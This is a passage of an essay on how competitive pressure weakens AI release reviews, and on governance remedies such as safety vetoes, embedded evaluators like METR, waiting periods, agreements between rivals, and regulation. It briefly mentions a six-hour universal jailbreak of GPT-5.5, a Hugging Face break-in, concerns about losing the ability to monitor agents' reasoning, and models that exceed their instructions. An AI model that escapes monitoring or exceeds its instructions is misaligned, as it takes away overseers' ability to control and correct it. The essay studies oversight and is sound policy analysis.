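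People who review AI models also can't see many of the near misses. If a would-be attacker gets dangerous advice from a model and then loses interest, the company may never find out. A reviewer who has approved ten models may therefore remember ten successes, some of which avoided harm only by luck. Colleagues who argued for delay will seem to have been wrong each time, and people may be less likely to listen to them about the eleventh model.

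Reviewers can draw opposite conclusions even from a visible near miss. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 before its launch. A reviewer could conclude that the process works because testers found the flaw in time, or that a model experts can break in six hours probably has other flaws. The second conclusion is the better reason to ask for more tests.

### What carries over to AI releases

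Together, the studies make it likely that AI companies review some models less carefully when a launch date or a rival's release is close. The FDA apparently became less careful as deadlines approached, even though it earns nothing from selling drugs. An AI company that profits from selling its models has an additional reason to hurry.

The size of the effect could be quite different at AI companies. FDA reviewers face a fixed date and a financial penalty, while an AI company usually sets its own launch date and can move it. That should make a bad decision easier to avoid, unless a rival's launch makes the date feel just as fixed. The drug studies also cover reviews that normally last months, so they cannot show what happens when outside evaluators have only days.

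Speed has benefits that a count of safety problems leaves out. Suppose a new drug would save 50 lives a month, and approving it two months sooner adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a hidden fault that would kill 1,000 people. Approving it sooner would save 100 lives and cause 20 deaths on average, so it is worth the risk. If a similar drug is already on sale and the new one would save only 5 extra lives a month, approving it sooner would save 10 lives and still cause 20 deaths on average, so waiting is better.

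Many AI releases resemble the second drug, because customers can keep using a model that is nearly as good while they wait. Releasing quickly is more beneficial when a model can do something new, such as find software flaws that attackers are about to exploit. A company can sometimes get much of that benefit without a general release, as Anthropic tried to do when it gave Mythos to selected defenders first.

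An outsider could look for the same pattern in AI by comparing incidents after hurried and unhurried releases. But even data on 337 drugs gave only a rough estimate for withdrawals, and no AI company has released nearly that many comparable models. Shortened tests and skipped checks would be easier to count than disasters, if companies recorded what they had planned before the pressure began.

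## What could protect a sign-off from competitive pressure?

Competitive pressure does the least harm to a release decision when someone who gains nothing from the launch can block the launch, and when rivals must follow the same rule. No arrangement in place by the end of November 2026 fully meets both conditions. The European Commission's powers come closest because they cover every company that offers models in the EU, but companies do not need the Commission's approval before a launch.

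| Arrangement | Pressure it reduces | How it can fail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety veto | Executives' wish to launch | Executives replace the person who holds it | Some needless delays |
| Control by founders or trustees | Demands from outside shareholders | Founders may want speed too | Shareholders cannot remove bad managers |
| Protection for staff who object | Fear of dismissal | The company gives another reason for the dismissal | Some secrets may leak |
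| Embedded evaluators | Temptation to play down bad results | Redactions, too few people, no power to stop a launch | Staff time and risk to trade secrets |
| Fixed rules | Bargaining over each launch | The company interprets or changes the rule | Delay even when a model is safe |
| Agreement between rivals | Fear of falling behind | Cheating, or rivals who never joined | Less competition for customers |
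| Law | Fear of falling behind | Slow, ill-informed or politically biased officials | Compliance work and later benefits |

### A veto inside the company

A safety officer's veto gives little protection if the chief executive can replace the officer after the first refusal. OpenAI's leadership appoints its safety advisers for one-year terms, so even if the company gave them a veto, they would need leadership's goodwill to be reappointed. The officer would be better protected with a term of several years, a budget set by the board, and a rule that only the board can order a dismissal. The investigators of the Columbia shuttle accident recommended a similar arrangement for NASA.

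Such an officer may be too cautious, so a company could let the chief executive overrule a refusal, in writing, as long as the board receives both sides' reasons a few days before the launch. The board would then know when it might need to step in, and the company would have a record of the doubts its leadership had overruled. No AI developer is known to work this way. Google DeepMind's internal councils have a veto, but outsiders don't know whether they have ever used it.

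### Who controls the board?

A board also needs enough support to make its decisions last. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, after he allegedly misled it. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign. He returned, and regained his board seat the following March. Directors who want to stop a launch now know that the staff may side with the chief executive, although this dispute was not about a particular launch.

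When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it kept most of the voting power away from investors. Zvi Mowshowitz described the five classes of share in his thezvi commentary on the prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | What it gives them |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | Ordinary votes and a share of the company's value |
| N | Google and Amazon, among others | A share of the company's value but no votes |
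| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The right to elect directors who will form a majority of the board, with a complication over one seat |
| F | The founders, who vote a single share together | 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues |
| E | Employees, mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity | Votes on special matters only |

The founders' share removes almost all the pressure that investors could apply by voting. A fund that wanted faster launches could buy every share on the market and still lose an ordinary vote. It could still sell its shares in protest, and a lower share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money. The founders' share also doesn't stop customers from leaving for a better model.

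Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which makes it a weaker check on the founders than on anyone else. He expects it to run the company once enough founders have left, and considers it a good governance body but not a safety body. The founders may care more about safety than most investors would. But Amodei is both a founder and the chief executive, and in 2024 Anthropic made another founder its Responsible Scaling Officer, so some of the people who approve a release could also help overrule the trustees. There is no public record of the Trust blocking a release.

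### Staff who object

Directors and trustees depend on employees to report problems, but employees may keep quiet if they fear for their jobs. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, whom the Wall Street Journal named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, including in work that involved an outside evaluator, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

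The researchers gave their account a week later. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

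In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three dismissed researchers warned that the company's statements about their dismissals had discouraged others from speaking freely. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not specify what the researchers had done, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

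Outsiders cannot tell who is right. All three researchers had posted about the dangers of AI in September, and Korbak had written that he was happy to be allowed to criticise OpenAI. The company therefore tolerated public criticism for at least a few weeks, which is weak evidence against the researchers' explanation. But both sides agree that the dispute was partly about contact with outside evaluators. Even if the researchers broke a rule, colleagues who don't know which rule may now tell evaluators less.

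A company can reduce this fear by writing down what staff may share. Anthropic lets its employees talk to METR's embedded team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture details, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). A company could also have an independent person review any dismissal of safety staff before it takes effect.

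California's SB 53 gives some protection by barring developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities, or to managers who can act on it. It does not list outside evaluators among the people they may tell. Lawmakers have some reason for caution, because if an employee told an evaluator about an unrepaired weakness in a model's filters and the information leaked, it could help attackers.

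The prospect of losing money can also keep people quiet. Transformer reported that Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 so that he could criticise it later. Few employees can afford to do that, but a company could let people who leave keep their equity and still criticise it.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months and does not have to negotiate access to each new model. Bank supervisors already work this way inside the largest banks. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

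METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Infobae reported that SecureBio, which does more limited reviews, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Some other evaluators can publish without permission and get more information than SecureBio, but have less access than METR.

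METR had begun a separate project at Anthropic before this arrangement, and that project is the best evidence so far of what deep access can achieve. METR's researchers worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed staff. UK AISI, by comparison, had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's own system cards had given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure on Anthropic's index of tests was 1.9 because it included unreleased models, which an evaluator limited to public models could not have included.

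METR also disagreed with Anthropic about one of the company's safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A speed-up range of 1.3 to 3 times is too wide to show whether progress has doubled, but without an outside reviewer the public would probably not have heard about the disagreement.

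Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the dangers worse (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his post). Both reasons are plausible, but a company could use them to hide almost anything important about its progress. A second evaluator, with no stake in the first one's conclusions, could check the redacted evidence in private.

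It matters who pays an evaluator, because one that depended on developers' fees would have the same reason to be lenient as the garages that lost business when they failed drivers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which also supports its research and engineering. A developer could withdraw these benefits, although METR would not be short of money, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

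METR's team may also be too small. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who objected that six people could not audit a frontier developer and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He still preferred the arrangement to none. Mowshowitz complained in thezvi that developers were not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they had promised, because they had intellectual property to protect.

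Even a large team with full access could not stop a launch. METR's November report is not known to have changed one.

### Rules set before a launch

Companies can make some decisions before they know which model or launch date they will affect. A company could set a minimum testing window, for example, so that an evaluator would not have to bargain for every extra day. The 20 working days in the EU's Code of Practice would be a reasonable start, but they should be counted only from when the evaluator receives the version the company plans to sell. Otherwise a company could meet the minimum by providing an early version for four weeks and the final one for two days.

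A company will lose fewer customers during a waiting period before release if its rivals have to wait too. The waiting period still delays some safe models, and urgent security repairs would need an exception. It also achieves little when the available tests cannot measure the model, a problem METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. Challenger's engineers could not prove that launching in the cold was dangerous, but a safety-case rule would have required the managers to show that it was safe. OpenAI's September proposal would apply much the same rule to certain training runs. Amodei has suggested similar checkpoints, where a model that reaches a set level of ability could not advance or go on sale without evidence of particular safety properties (NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*).

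A company that both writes and judges its own safety case can convince itself to proceed. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Altman wants developers to agree on how to test each other's safety cases, with experts looking for flaws by the time a company first uses the model. Safety cases are still too new in AI to have much of a track record.

A limit on total risk, like the one for a nuclear plant, would make product teams share a fixed allowance. A team that wanted to launch a riskier agent might first have to persuade another team to retire an old model. For now, such a limit could cover only failures that companies can count.

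### What would a waiting period achieve?

Anthropic announced on 30 November that after training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model to improve the abilities of later ones. Safety research is exempt. Amodei recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The aim is to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next version.

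A waiting period delays research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose they work *k* times as fast with the new model. In a wait of *w* days, they complete work that would have taken *w*/*k* days with the new model. The wait therefore sets them back by

*w*(1 − 1/*k*) days

| Speed with the new model, compared with the old one | Research lost in a 14-day wait | In a 60-day wait | In a 90-day wait |
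|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |

The waiting rule causes little delay when the new model hardly helps to build the next one, and much more when AI does a large part of that work, which is when a company has most reason to slow down. In an extreme case where each model could build its successor almost at once, a 14-day wait would still allow about 26 generations a year, compared with six for a 60-day wait and four for a 90-day wait.

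Fourteen days also leave little time to study the model, because only ten are working days, half of what the EU's Code suggests for evaluations. But Amodei argues that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and a company acting alone would lose more ground to competitors if it waited longer.

Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier and which work counts as safety research. A better tool for finding a model's mistakes, for instance, could both advance the frontier and improve safety. Embedded evaluators could check these decisions, but nothing obliges the company to keep the rule. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

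Anthropic also has a strong commercial reason to shorten the wait. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. But Freedom Bunker reported that Amodei distinguishes AI that helps researchers from AI that builds its successor without any human involvement, and calls the second dangerous and ill-advised. The two may be hard to tell apart as humans do less of the work.

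### Agreements between rivals

If every company waited, none would fall behind. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He did not specify the first limit or when it should take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

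Pachocki would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives the logarithms of the models' perplexities on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.5 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at around 2.0, but does not know what they would be. The 2.0 figure is an extrapolation, not his proposed limit.

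Perplexity would give companies a number they could agree on and measure before a model is ready for sale. But companies use different data, so their scores are not directly comparable. Later training can also make a model more capable without changing its score from the first stage of training, and a low score does not mean a model is dangerous. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

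The agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint was harder to sustain when firms could hide their progress, and companies can hide most of what they do with unreleased models. Developers outside the agreement could also catch up during a pause. According to WPXI, Amodei believes American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so they could lose their lead if they alone paused for longer. Amodei wants democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, but acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify.

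Companies that agree to hold back better products may look like a cartel under competition law, because customers get less choice and the companies can charge more for what they already sell. According to NDTV Profit, Amodei therefore wants governments to allow limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. An exemption could let companies share test results and agree on capability limits while forbidding them to discuss prices or divide up customers. Having a public agency set the limits would be safer, because companies might choose limits that keep out a smaller competitor.

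### Laws and the power to block a release

A law can bind rivals who would never sign an agreement. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

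The Commission's power to withdraw a model probably matters more than its power to fine. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September was $35 billion, according to thezvi, so a 3% fine would be about $1 billion, roughly what its newer models may earn in a week. But the Commission will usually act after a launch, which is too late for a model that anyone can download, and it has had these powers for only four months.

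American states have relied mainly on disclosure. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says Anthropic supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which would make developers reveal their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Disclosure makes it riskier for a company to cut corners secretly, but it doesn't require a reviewer to approve the launch. Mowshowitz doubts that the documents will always describe what companies really do. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main policy, and he sees the framework as written for the law and the main policy as the one "for real".

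The federal government has mostly left companies to regulate themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that six companies pledged in the White House accord of 29 September to work with outside auditors or evaluators. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that nobody can sue a company for breaking it. Two days after the signing, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed the three researchers. Whatever the reason for their dismissal, the researchers could not use the accord to challenge it.

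The US government has intervened at least once. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models. The order shows that the government can quickly restrict who may use a model, but it is a poor example of a safety review, because a limit based on nationality does nothing about misuse by Americans or about a model that exceeds its instructions.

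Amodei wants something closer to aviation regulation. In his essay on policy, he proposed requiring outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and giving the government power to block models that pose unacceptable risks. According to Diario TI, the November version would also let regulators block training and internal use. Those powers would cover dangers that arise before any release, like the Hugging Face break-in.

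Amodei opposes any rule that would let companies escape liability simply by complying with safety law, so they would still have to pay for the harm they cause through negligence. Liability raises *s*, the company's share of the harm, which makes delay more worthwhile. It cannot raise *s* to 1 for a disaster that would bankrupt the company, which is why Amodei and Mowshowitz both want regulation as well.

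### Would regulation do more harm than good?

Freedom Bunker, a weak source, reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that established companies would write the rules and use them to keep others out. Fixed costs make this a reasonable worry. A review that cost $20 million would take 2% of the yearly revenue of a company earning $1 billion, but less than 0.1% of Anthropic's. Amodei answers that only frontier companies should have to comply. That would protect most start-ups, but not one that is about to become a serious rival. A government could reduce the problem by charging for reviews in proportion to revenue.

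Regulation can also delay useful products. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that rules written before anyone understands a technology may miss its real dangers. For that reason he considered disclosure enough in 2023 and 2024, but he thinks models such as Mythos have since made the dangers clear. Staged access would preserve some of the benefits, for instance by letting hospitals and software companies use a model to fix flaws in their software while testing continues.

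Some critics consider his proposals too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" systems. A ban would remove the pressure to rush towards such systems if governments could enforce it everywhere. It would also give up any benefits those systems might bring, and lawmakers would have to define them before anyone had built one.

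The most serious objection is that the power to block models could be misused politically. An official could block a model because its developer has annoyed the government, or approve a friend's model too easily. Le Pogam complains that Amodei spends pages on how to control AI and none on how to control the regulator. This is unfair to Amodei's earlier essay, in which he proposes limiting the blocking power to the four named dangers and calls for safeguards against favouritism, though he leaves most of those safeguards to be worked out.

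Written reasons, published standards and a quick appeal to a court would make favouritism harder. A time limit on each review would stop officials from blocking a product by delaying indefinitely. But the FDA's experience suggests that reviewers make worse decisions as a deadline approaches, and lawmakers would have to decide what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. Allowing the launch would give the company a reason to make the review difficult to finish, while forbidding it would let a hostile official block the model by doing nothing.
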